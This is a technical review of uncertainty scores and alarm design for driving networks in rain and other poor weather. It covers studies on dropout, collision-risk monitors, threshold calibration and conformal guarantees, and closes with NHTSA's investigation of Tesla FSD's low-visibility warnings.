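Across all weather conditions, the car stayed within the boundaries in 91% of runs with variational inference and 77% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but its success rate was 87% across all conditions without rain and 58% with rain included. For rain to lower the rate that much, at least about a third of all runs must have been rainy, even if every rainy run failed.

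A perfect score in clear weather therefore did not predict how the model behaved in rain. But the study reports no uncertainty values for the rainy runs, so it doesn't show whether the spread of the dropout network's predictions would have given a warning.

The same study tested a warning system on a different task, driving on a road with a parked car 40 m ahead. The system measured confidence as the share of sampled networks whose steering angle was close to the chosen one. If that share fell below 70%, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. If it fell below 60%, the car braked and prompted the operator to take over. High mutual information also slowed the car, even when the share was high.

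With variational inference, these rules raised the share of safe runs in unfamiliar conditions from 0% to 90%, and the car never stopped unnecessarily in the familiar environment. The result is strong, but it covers only one obstacle in fixed weather, and the researchers set the thresholds after watching how uncertainty behaved on the approach to that obstacle. An engineer can't do this for weather the car has not yet driven in.

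### A small rise in unfamiliar weather

*Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) came closer to measuring how weather affects steering uncertainty. It used an existing network that had learned steering and throttle from two hours of human driving in one CARLA town. Its uncertainty score combined the spread of predictions across 20 dropout passes with the change in that spread since the previous frame. This score predicted collisions, lane violations and kerb contact better than the spread alone did.

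They recorded 9,600 frames in each of several conditions and reported the median score for each navigation command. The table shows the four conditions with other traffic, and the last column averages the four medians.

| | Follow road | Turn left | Turn right | Go straight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, seen weather | 0.739 | 0.823 | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.783 |
| Training town, unseen weather | 0.737 | 0.870 | 0.903 | 0.757 | 0.817 |
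| New town, seen weather | 0.759 | 0.852 | 0.881 | 0.815 | 0.827 |
| New town, unseen weather | 0.740 | 0.809 | 0.952 | 0.753 | 0.814 |

Cui and colleagues report an average uncertainty of 0.791 for seen weather and 0.815 for unseen weather, and describe this as a general rise. The seen-weather average also includes frames from empty roads, which had the lowest uncertainty. Excluding those frames raises that average to 0.805 and reduces the difference from 0.024 to 0.010.

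In the new town, unseen weather lowered the median for three of the four commands. The differences between commands were much larger than the effect of weather, so an alarm with a single threshold would respond more to right turns than to unseen weather. The comparison labels weather only as seen or unseen, so it does not measure the effect of rain specifically.

The score was more useful for choosing training data. The researchers started with a small training set and added either the recordings with the highest uncertainty or the same amount chosen at random. In a test of intersections in the new town, the network trained with the high-uncertainty recordings completed 51% of the routes, compared with 34% for the one trained with random recordings. Uncertainty can therefore help engineers decide what to record even when it changes too little to detect a change in weather.

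### Monitoring the image or the steering output

A monitor can also check the input image instead of the steering network. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2020) introduced SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on normal driving and rebuilds unfamiliar frames less accurately, so a large reconstruction error serves as a warning. The tests in the Udacity simulator included rain, fog, snow and darkness.

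*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared this approach with dropout and deep ensembles in the same simulator. Both dropout and ensembles predicted failures better, and the ensembles caught most failures without false alarms, a large improvement on the 28% false-positive rate from 2018. But a simulated track varies far less than real roads do, so this result is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic.

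Results from a simulator may not carry over to a physical vehicle either. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three steering networks on a 1:16 scale car and on a simulated copy of the car and its 11-metre track. They trained each network separately for the two environments, and under normal conditions all three completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

The researchers then applied 19 image corruptions, including imitation rain, fog, frost and snow, at five strengths while the cars drove. Across the four weather corruptions, the networks completed 4 of 60 simulated laps and 7 of 60 physical laps without a failure. The car left the track and could not return in 50 of the simulated laps and 49 of the physical ones.

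These filters changed only the camera image, so they didn't reduce tyre grip or lengthen braking distances as real rain does. The pooled results don't show whether the rain filter degraded performance as much as the fog or frost filters.

Even on uncorrupted images, the variance across dropout passes was generally higher on the physical car than in the simulator, although the steering angles were statistically indistinguishable. Stocco and colleagues suggest that changing light and image noise caused the difference. A threshold set in the simulator would therefore flag more ordinary frames on the physical car, and engineers would have to reset it using data from real drives.

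They also used the simulator's uncertainty to choose which physical tests to run, and report that this halved the number of tests. They selected only scenarios whose uncertainty was above the median, so a reduction of roughly half follows largely from that choice. The benefit depends on how many physical failures the skipped tests would have revealed.

### Predicting other road users' paths

Many trajectory models take a list of tracked road users and a map as input, not camera images, so rain affects them only through errors in those inputs. If an upstream detector misses a cyclist in the spray, the model outputs neither a path nor an uncertainty estimate for that cyclist.

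The vehicle-motion part of *Shifts*, a 2021 collection of datasets from Yandex and academic partners, has training scenes from dry weather in Moscow and shifted test scenes from other cities that include rain and snow. It is a good test of whether a model's uncertainty rises when people drive differently on wet roads. It can't be used to measure how drops on a lens affect uncertainty, because the models receive processed tracks and maps. The overall error on the shifted scenes also combines the effects of weather and a new city.

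*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, the 2026 study with the rainy street scene described at the start, addresses one way rain can affect a trajectory model. The method builds its map from the car's own cameras, so map errors caused by rain can carry over into the predicted paths. It estimates the map twice, using features from two depths of the same image network. It treats large differences in position or class between the two estimates as a sign of uncertainty, and passes this signal to the trajectory model along with the map.

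The researchers tested the method on nuScenes, predicting three seconds of movement from the previous two seconds. They measured the average distance between the true path and the closest of six predicted paths, and the share of cases in which even the best prediction ended more than two metres off. The table shows two of the eight combinations of map and trajectory models they tried.

| | Average distance, no uncertainty | Average distance, earlier method | Average distance, new method | Misses, no uncertainty | Misses, earlier method | Misses, new method |
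|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2-Centerline with HiVT | 0.379 m | 0.373 m | 0.343 m | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| MapTRv2 with DenseTNT | 1.214 m | 1.262 m | 1.099 m | 41.4% | 39.1% | 42.3% |

The method lowered the average distance in all eight combinations, but misses rose in some, as in the second row. These figures pool dry and rainy scenes, so they don't show whether the map signal helps more in rain. They also measure the accuracy of the predicted paths, which can improve even if the uncertainty values are poor.

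The position signal would be awkward to use as an alarm because it can be negative. As printed, its formula is the average of $\mu\ln(\mu/\mu')$, where μ and μ′ are the two estimates of a coordinate. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.11, while 0.4 and 0.5 give −0.09, although the disagreement is the same size. A trajectory network can learn to interpret both signs, but a threshold on the value would miss half of such cases.

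The two estimates also share most of one image network. If the shared early layers represent a reflection as a lane marking, both estimates can contain the same false marking, and the difference between them may stay small.

### Predicting collisions directly

Early collision-risk models learned from scripted scenes. For *Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving* (2017), Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor simulated two cars approaching an intersection and trained a network on sequences of five frames. With three cameras, the network identified collisions and near misses correctly in 82% of cases, compared with 71% with a dashboard camera alone. Accuracy was just over 68% on scenes that did not resemble the training data.

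In simulations where the weather never changed, Strickland and colleagues used dropout passes to get a distribution of collision probabilities for each scene. The distribution was wide when the other car was far away and narrowed once it became clear that the cars would miss each other. For an oncoming car in the opposite lane, the passes at first split into two groups, one predicting a collision and one a miss. They suggest treating this split differently from a single wide peak.

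Current research has moved to end-to-end planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for the car to follow. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small monitor, RiskMonitor, to four such planners without changing them. During training, the collision loss penalizes a planner whenever its path comes too close to another road user. RiskMonitor learns to predict from the planner's internal activations whether that loss would be above zero.

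RiskMonitor uses a form of loss prediction, in which a second network estimates how wrong the first one is. Unlike most uncertainty scores, which respond to any kind of uncertainty, it learns to predict a single kind of mistake. A simpler version takes as input the planner's internal representations of its own path and of the other road users. A fuller version also receives the distances between the planned path and each road user's predicted positions over the next three seconds.

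The researchers trained the monitors on nuScenes and tested them on 150 held-out scenes. They counted a plan as a collision if it brought the car within one metre of another road user, which happened in 7.4% to 8.1% of test frames, depending on the planner. These collisions are hypothetical, because the recorded car did not follow the plan. The AUROC in the table measures how well a score separates colliding plans from safe ones. A random score would have an average precision of about 8%.

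| Method | AUROC, UniAD | Average precision, UniAD | AUROC, VAD | Average precision, VAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of path endpoints, dropout | 0.64 | 11.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Spread of path endpoints, ensemble | 0.60 | 10.7% | 0.63 | 12.7% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.76 | 17.3% | 0.71 | 19.4% |
| Overlap rule | 0.79 | 36.6% | 0.72 | 37.9% |
| Overlap rule, vote of five planners | 0.82 | 42.7% | 0.70 | 30.4% |
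| RiskMonitor, simpler version | 0.82 | 36.0% | 0.85 | 40.2% |
| RiskMonitor, with distances | 0.90 | 61.8% | 0.91 | 51.0% |

The four planners include UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive. The Gaussian mixture turns the predicted paths of other road users into a probability of collision, and the overlap rule checks whether those paths touch the planned one. The fuller RiskMonitor had the highest AUROC and average precision on all four planners, though on SparseDrive its lead over the overlap rule in average precision could have been due to chance.

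With both methods of repeating the prediction, the spread of the paths was a poor indicator of collisions, because it measures disagreement about the plan and not where the plan lies relative to other road users. For example, five planners may disagree harmlessly about which of two empty lanes to use, or agree on a path that hits a parked van.

The overlap rule shows how the risk signal depends on perception. It gave a score above zero to only 45–61% of collisions. In the others, the predicted road users did not touch the planned path, so the rule gave the plan a risk score of zero. A detector that misplaces or loses road users in rain would make such cases more common.

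Xiong and colleagues also counted events instead of frames, because one dangerous situation spans several frames. With one false alarm every two minutes, the fuller RiskMonitor detected 34–54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71–84%. Both false-alarm rates are far too high for a car on the road, but the test drives total only about 50 minutes, too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

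They then connected the monitor to the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that creates dangerous versions of recorded scenes. UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs without a monitor, 33.3% with the overlap rule and 23.7% with the fuller RiskMonitor. Every NeuroNCAP scenario is dangerous, so the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would brake unnecessarily. The fuller monitor was weakest in head-on situations, where collisions fell only from 85.2% to 55.6%.

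### What nuScenes can show about rain

The RiskMonitor results pool wet and dry scenes. The planners and monitors trained on nuScenes, which includes rainy frames, so they are not clear-weather models.

Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in the experiment, depending on the planner, involved an object the planner had not detected. The simpler RiskMonitor still rated most of the plans behind these collisions riskier than safe plans. However, it caught a smaller share of them than of other collisions when the alarm threshold let 10% of safe frames trigger a false alarm. Rain makes detectors miss more people and buses, so it would probably raise the share of undetected objects, and RiskMonitor could then miss more collisions.

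UniAD forecasts movement only for road users it tracks. The monitor cannot score a frame without a tracked vehicle, so the researchers excluded 1,369 of the 6,019 test frames. The road was presumably empty in most of those frames. In heavy rain, however, a frame could lack a tracked vehicle because the detector had lost the car ahead, and the monitor would then give no warning.

Researchers could separate the wet test scenes using the dataset's weather tags, but the result would be imprecise. The test set has 67 to 115 collision episodes per planner. If a fifth of them occurred in rain, roughly the rainy share of the dataset's frames, there would be only 13 to 23 per planner.

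### When rain erases the evidence of danger

No published study appears to have trained a collision-risk model only on clear images and then tested its uncertainty in rain. Such a study should test for the failure suggested by the theory of reversion described earlier.

Suppose 1% of training scenes are risky. A model that can extract nothing useful from a rainy image falls back to that share and outputs a risk of 1%. The entropy is

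$$-0.01\ln 0.01 - 0.99\ln 0.99 = 0.056 ,$$

out of a possible 0.693. The output therefore means "safe", and the uncertainty score means "certain", although the model has no information about the scene.

Crash prediction is an extreme case of the class imbalance discussed earlier. Crashes are so rare that a model that falls back on the base rate will have near-zero predicted risk and near-zero entropy.

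The effect is worst in the scenes that matter most. Suppose 97% of clear scenes are ordinary, with a predicted risk of 0.1%, and 3% are dangerous, with a predicted risk of 30%. The average is about 1%, matching the training data. If rain then erases all the evidence, the outputs change as follows:

| | Risk, clear | Risk, rain | Entropy, clear | Entropy, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes (97%) | 0.1% | 1% | 0.008 | 0.056 |
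| Dangerous scenes (3%) | 30% | 1% | 0.611 | 0.056 |
| Average | 1% | 1% | 0.026 | 0.056 |

Average entropy more than doubles in rain, and the shift AUROC is 0.97. But in dangerous scenes, predicted risk and entropy both drop sharply, and the model can no longer tell these scenes from ordinary ones at all. Average entropy and shift AUROC alone would not show this failure.

Calibration would not reveal the failure, as with other constant predictions. Even if rain doubled the true risk from 1% to 2%, the expected calibration error would be only 0.01.

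Repeating the prediction doesn't help if every copy of the model returns the same default value, but a feature density score could still show that the image is unfamiliar.

Real rain would rarely remove all of the evidence. Suppose it removes half of it, so that the model's log-odds move halfway to those of the 1% base rate. The predicted risk in a dangerous scene then falls from 30% to about 6%, and the entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.23. An alarm set at 10% risk would go off for this scene in clear weather but not in rain, although the danger is the same.

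The training method can change the value to which a model reverts. RiskMonitor's training gives the colliding and safe plans equal total weight, to compensate for the rarity of collisions. A model trained this way and left without evidence should output about 50%, the point of maximum entropy. If *p* is the risk that ordinary training would give and π is the share of risky scenes, equal weighting with the usual cross-entropy loss changes the output to

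$$p_{\text{bal}} = \frac{p\,(1-\pi)}{p\,(1-\pi) + (1-p)\,\pi} .$$

In the example, the model would output 9% for ordinary clear scenes, 98% for dangerous clear scenes and 50% for rainy scenes with no evidence, so entropy would be highest in the rainy scenes. RiskMonitor would also output 50% when there is no evidence, but its other values would differ because it uses a modified loss.

The weighted output is no longer a probability of collision. If engineers convert it back to one before passing it to the planner, the predictions for rainy scenes return to 1% and the warning disappears, so they would have to compute the uncertainty score before the conversion. Nobody seems to have tested whether RiskMonitor behaves this way on rainy images, and reflections or drops on the lens could still raise or lower its output.

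The decision rule can also make reversion safer. If a crash is *k* times as bad as needless braking, braking is worthwhile when the risk exceeds $1/(1+k)$. With *k* = 50, that threshold is about 2%, and a car whose model outputs 1% would carry on at full speed. With *k* = 1,000, it is about 0.1%, and the same output would make the car slow down whenever rain erased the evidence. That would fit Kang and colleagues' suggestion to make the constant output a cautious decision, but a threshold this low would also make the car brake often in clear weather.

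## Turning a score into an alarm

An uncertainty score becomes an alarm once an engineer picks a threshold and decides what the car will do when the score crosses it. A poor threshold or response can make the alarm ineffective, even if the score is good.

### Choosing a threshold

The usual method needs no rainy images. An engineer runs the network on *n* clear validation images that it did not see in training and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position

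$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and α = 5%, this is the 950th score. A new clear image from the same distribution then has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

That 5% is an average over all the validation sets the engineer might have collected. With 999 independent images, the false-alarm rate on the road will usually lie between 3.7% and 6.4%. But video frames are far from independent. If the 999 frames come from ten drives, they cover only ten sets of streets and lighting conditions, and a tunnel may set off the alarm if none of those drives went through one. Setting a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 frames this way requires at least 99,999 clear frames.

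The rule for applying a threshold can matter as much as the score. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested several rules on a network that traces blood vessels in retinal images and refers doubtful pixels to a clinician. One rule set the threshold from each image's own scores. With the better of two uncertainty scores, it referred 25% of the pixels and cut the error rate among the rest by about 80%. The worst combination of score and rule achieved less than a third of that reduction with the same network and images.

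A threshold taken from an image's own scores would work poorly for a rain alarm because it would rise with the uncertainty, as Landgraf and colleagues' median threshold does.

### Most alarms can be false

How often an alarm is right depends on how common rain is. If a share π of frames is rainy, and the alarm catches a share *h* of those and has a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

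$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f} .$$

The earlier example with two normal curves one standard deviation apart had *h* = 26% and *f* = 5%. If 10% of frames are rainy, 1,000 frames contain 100 rainy ones and 900 clear ones. The alarm flags 26 of the rainy frames and 45 of the clear ones, so only 26 of the 71 alarms, or 37%, are right. In a test set with equal numbers of rainy and clear images, 84% of alarms would be right. In a dry region with 1% rainy frames, only 5% would be. The shift AUROC is 0.76 in all three cases.

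A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate means 1,800 flagged frames in every hour of clear driving. To reduce this to one an hour, the engineer would have to raise the threshold to about four standard deviations above the average score on clear frames. The alarm would then flag only about one rainy frame in 800.

### Pooling frames

Rain usually lasts for minutes, so an alarm doesn't have to judge each frame alone. Suppose it averages the scores of *n* frames, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of frames has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is

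$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n} .$$

The table shows the share of rainy stretches the alarm catches in the same example, with the threshold reset each time to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Frames averaged | Independent frames | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 10 | 94% | 38% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 41% |

Averaging independent frames removes almost all the random variation. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance is common to all the frames, and averaging does not reduce that half. For instance, a tree-lined street might raise the score of every frame, and the average does not show whether the trees or light rain raised it. The alarm never catches more than about 41%, however many frames it averages.

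Frames far apart in time should be less correlated, so ten frames spread over two minutes provide more information than ten from the same second. Spreading them out delays the alarm, though, and a car travelling at 25 metres a second covers 3 km in two minutes. If other cars have driven the same road in clear weather, an engineer could also subtract the usual score for that stretch, which would remove much of what the frames' scores have in common.

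### Tests on batches and streams

An average can miss a change that doesn't move it. In rain, faded objects may raise uncertainty in some frames while reflections lower it in others, leaving the average where it was. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores instead. For every value *s*, it takes the share of recent scores below *s* and the share of clear validation scores below *s*, and then finds the largest gap between the two:

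$$D = \max_s \big| F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{clear}}(s) \big| .$$

With 50 recent frames and 1,000 clear ones, a gap of about 0.20 is significant at the 5% level. The gap between the two normal curves in the example is 0.38, so 50 independent frames would usually be enough to detect it.

Consecutive frames violate the test's assumption that scores are independent. A car waiting at a red light in sunshine records 50 nearly identical frames with nearly identical scores. These scores lack the spread of those in the validation set, so the test raises a false alarm. Comparing the recent window with windows of the same length from clear drives, including stops, would largely avoid this. Running the test repeatedly also causes false alarms, about three an hour for a test at the 5% level that runs once a minute.

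For a continuous stream, engineers can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed a reference value *c*, and the total never falls below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - c) .$$

The best value of *c* in the example is 0.5, halfway between the clear and rainy averages. Scores of 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 then give totals of 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. In clear weather the total tends to fall back to zero, and in rain it climbs by 0.5 per score on average. With one independent score per second and an alarm at a total of 10, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every 39 hours and a delay of about 20 seconds in detecting rain. Using the total is far better than judging single frames, but a minute on the tree-lined street could still raise it.

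Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024), in *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, estimated the weather itself rather than testing whether the images had changed. They generated 635,000 images with random weather in the CARLA simulator and trained a normalising flow, the kind of network described with the density scores. It turns one image into a probability distribution over six quantities, including rainfall, water on the ground and fog. They then extended the method to pool a batch of 1,000 images, which could come from one car or from several cars that share data.

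They predicted a distribution because one image often fits several kinds of weather. In their example, two very different weather settings produced almost identical images, but their average produced an image unlike either. A model that gives a single best guess could therefore predict weather that doesn't match the image.

Halin and colleagues also compared the estimated weather with the conditions in which engineers have shown a system to be safe. This comparison could make a more useful alarm than a statistical test, which detects a change but doesn't identify it. However, all their single-image models were overconfident, and the images were simulated.

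### Guarantees on missed objects

A threshold set on scores from clear-weather images limits false alarms, but an engineer may care more about missed pedestrians. Conformal risk control sets a threshold that keeps an average error below a chosen limit. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used it to set the confidence cut-off below which an object detector discards boxes.

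For each labelled calibration image *i*, they measured $L_i(\tau)$, the share of objects that the detector misses at a cut-off of τ. A higher cut-off discards more boxes and so can only increase the misses. For a limit α, the method chooses the highest cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha .$$

The last term on the left adds one imaginary image in which the detector misses every object, to protect against calibrating on too few images. With a limit of 20% and 100 calibration images, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects on average in those images. With only ten images, it may miss at most 12%.

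The method then guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most α. This requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. The guarantee applies to the average over images, so the detector may still miss every object in a particular frame.

Rain breaks the exchangeability of calibration and test images. Taylor and colleagues explain that under an arbitrary shift, the limit on the error rises by the total-variation distance between the calibration and test distributions, summed over the calibration images and multiplied by the largest possible loss, here 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If it were only 0.01 for each of 100 calibration images, the sum would be 1, and the guarantee would allow the detector to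 miss everything.

An alarm gives a lower bound on this distance. If it flags a share *h* of rainy images and a share *f* of clear ones, the distance is at least *h* − *f*. In Keser and colleagues' test, an alarm based on CLIP features caught 78% of ACDC's rain images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the distance was at least 0.73. The better an alarm separates rain from clear weather, the stronger the evidence that a guarantee from clear images no longer applies. A variant of the method gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the current one, but engineers must choose the weights by judgement because the distance is unknown in practice.

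Taylor and colleagues instead calibrated a separate cut-off for each kind of weather. They used YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs, without changing its weights, and limited the share of missed objects to 20%.

| Test images | Cut-off calibrated on | Objects missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
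| DAWN, fog | All kinds of weather together | 25.1% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | The same conditions | at most 20% | 43–117 |

Separate cut-offs kept the misses within the limit, but at night the detector then produced up to 117 false boxes per image, output that a planner could hardly use. Even at the lowest cut-off, the detector missed 11–18% of objects, so no cut-off could guarantee a lower miss rate. Separate cut-offs also require the car to identify the weather, and the team's own camera-based weather estimators failed to single out fog, the one kind of weather in DAWN where the shared cut-off failed.

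### A price for each missed object

Because the number of false boxes varied so much, Taylor and colleagues proposed letting the engineer set their price. The setting λ is the number of false boxes the engineer would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has a probability *p* of being real, keeping it costs 1 − *p* false boxes on average, while dropping it costs λ*p*. Keeping it is therefore worthwhile when

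$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda} ,$$

which has the same form as the braking rule in the previous section. With λ = 10, the software keeps every box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real.

The researchers estimated *p* with a separate model that uses the detector's outputs for each box, such as its class probabilities, size and overlap with other boxes. They trained it on 21,831 frames from BDD100K. The estimates were almost perfectly calibrated on other BDD100K frames, but in DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes with estimates near the 9.1% cut-off were real. So in fog the software dropped boxes it should have kept, and a setting of 10 behaved more like a setting of 5.

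Under this rule, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought almost no benefit, with a total cost between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This doesn't contradict the table, because a fixed limit on misses forces the detector to accept any number of false boxes, whereas a fixed weight on each error lets it miss more objects when catching them would add too many false boxes. The formula doesn't determine whether an engineer should accept those extra misses at night, which is a question about safety.

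The team also tried to choose a threshold for each image from its pixels, the pattern of confidence scores and the detector's internal features. All three attempts failed tests the team had specified in advance. On BDD100K, chance accounted for 87–91% of the advantage of choosing the perfect threshold for each image. This is fairly strong evidence against using one uncertainty score per image to adjust a detector's threshold, at least for this detector. The team has yet to fully evaluate the method or establish a guarantee on misses under the new rule.

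### Monitors that look for bad weather directly

A separate network can estimate the damage to the image without using the driving network's uncertainty at all. In Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, a small network estimates the severity of 12 kinds of damage, including rain, fog, glare and a blocked lens, from one image. It learned from KITTI street images with simulated damage, so the correct severities were known. It then combines the severities $s_i$, each between 0 and 1, into a health index:

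$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1-s_i)^{c_i} .$$

The exponents $c_i$ reflect how dangerous Aher considers each kind of damage. Rain has an exponent of 1.10 and a blocked lens has 1.84. Rain with a severity of 0.3 lowers the index from 1 to 0.68, which Aher classes as degraded. A blocked lens of the same severity lowers it to 0.52, which Aher classes as critical. Both together lower it to 0.35.

The monitor was not trained on DAWN, but it identified the dataset's real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) of 84.2%. DAWN has no matched clear images, so this figure presumably measures how well the monitor tells the three conditions apart. It doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms in clear weather.

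Aher also tested whether the monitor gave a warning before a YOLOv8 detector failed on simulated damage. A warning meant an index below 0.8, and failure meant the loss of 20% of the detector's mean average precision. On the severity scale from 0 to 1, the warning came 0.3 before the failure in rain, 0.5 in fog and 0.7 in snow. These margins don't translate into seconds, because severity can rise through the whole margin almost at once in a cloudburst.

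A long lead also means that the monitor warns while the detector still works fairly well, and a monitor that always warned would have the longest lead. By the index's formula, rain should trigger the warning at a severity of about 0.2, so the detector probably failed at about 0.5. Between those levels, it had lost less than a fifth of its accuracy. The monitor also warned for all 12 kinds of damage, although five of them, including glare and sensor noise, never made the detector fail. If the alarm is meant to flag errors, many of these warnings were false.

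The detector's own confidence, averaged over its boxes, had a surprisingly high correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy as the damage increased, but the confidence fell too late to give a warning by Aher's criteria. The health index had a median correlation of 0.95 across the seven kinds of damage that made the detector fail. The mean was 0.83 because the correlation for a blocked lens was only 0.25. Drops on the lens could cause a similar problem, since their effect depends on whether they cover a road user.

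Weather monitors also need a definition of rain. Most earlier weather classifiers gave a yes-or-no label for each condition, which describes drizzle in sunshine poorly. Bi, You and Gevers (2024), in *Modeling Weather Uncertainty for Multi-weather Co-Presence Estimation*, therefore trained a network to give a separate probability to each of several conditions in an image. They used 16,078 images from a video game, where the software controls the mix of weather.

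Even a network built to recognise wet roads can fail on conditions between its classes. In their master's thesis, *Uncertainty-Aware Weather-Related Road Surface Condition Classification*, Bergman and Kulaglic (2026) trained a classifier on dry, wet and snowy roads and tested seven ways of detecting unfamiliar images. Two of the methods that use the network's features detected unrelated photographs and textures almost perfectly. On slush and glare, no method beat the two baselines, one of which was the probability of the top class. Slush is the more realistic test because cars meet it in winter.

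### Unknown objects in bad weather

Bad weather can set off an alarm meant for unknown objects, such as a fallen crate. Suppose familiar road pixels have a score of 0 in clear weather, a crate has a score of 3, and the alarm threshold is 1.5. If rain adds 2 to every pixel, the whole road exceeds the threshold. Subtracting the image's median score, which is now 2, returns the road to 0 and the crate to 3, so only the crate exceeds the threshold. The correction fails for a puddle that covers a small part of the road, because the puddle raises the score only locally, as a crate does.

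Shoeb and colleagues compiled false-positive rates for many detectors of unknown objects. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of obstacle pixels and measured the share of ordinary pixels it also flagged. The table shows results for some of these detectors on the two benchmarks mentioned with the density scores.

| Method | Conditions like Cityscapes | Including night and snow |
|---|---|---|
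| Feature density | 10.4% | 46.4% |
| Dropout | 35.6% | 50.3% |
| Softmax confidence | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Maximized Entropy | 9.7% | 0.75% |
| RbA | 22.6% | 0.08% |

Feature density flagged nearly half of the ordinary pixels in the varied conditions, and dropout flagged just over half. But false positives fell for the other methods, so the obstacles in that benchmark may be easier to find. The figures are not broken down by weather and include no rain.

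Maximized Entropy and this version of RbA both used outlier exposure, which adds unrelated objects to the training images and trains the network to treat them as unknown. Without outlier exposure, RbA's false-positive rate in the varied conditions was 3.3% instead of 0.08%. The network learns what an unfamiliar object looks like, so it is less likely to treat every unfamiliar pixel as part of one. Shoeb and colleagues warn that the network may overfit to the kinds of object it was shown.

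Other methods try to separate weather from objects explicitly. ATTA first estimates whether the whole image has shifted and, if so, adapts the network to the new conditions before detecting unknown pixels. Its false-positive rate on the benchmark with night and snow was 2.8%, far below that of feature density but above those of several methods that don't adapt. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) instead trains the network on generated images that contain both changed conditions and new objects, so that it learns to keep its usual labels under the changed conditions and assign high uncertainty only to the new objects.

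### Tesla's visibility warnings

US regulators are investigating whether a system already on the road warns drivers early enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires driver supervision. NHTSA began with four crashes and aimed to assess whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

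NHTSA closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The analysis focuses on what NHTSA (2026) calls the degradation detection system, and on whether it can alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

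NHTSA's analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla updated the detection system after that death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and box confidence can't reveal those failures either.

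The case involves sun glare, fog and airborne dust, so it is only indirect evidence about rain. Glare can also appear within a second as a car rounds a bend, which leaves no time to pool frames over a minute. NHTSA's published summaries don't describe how Tesla's detection works. They give the number of crashes but not the number of drives on which a warning came in time, so a miss rate can't be calculated from them. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that data limits had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

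On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request also covers a 2024 change to how the car displays the warning, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. Tesla reportedly changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, which might have made even a correct detection easier for a driver to overlook.

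NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). The analysis still appeared to be under way in October 2026, when Digital Trends described it in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.
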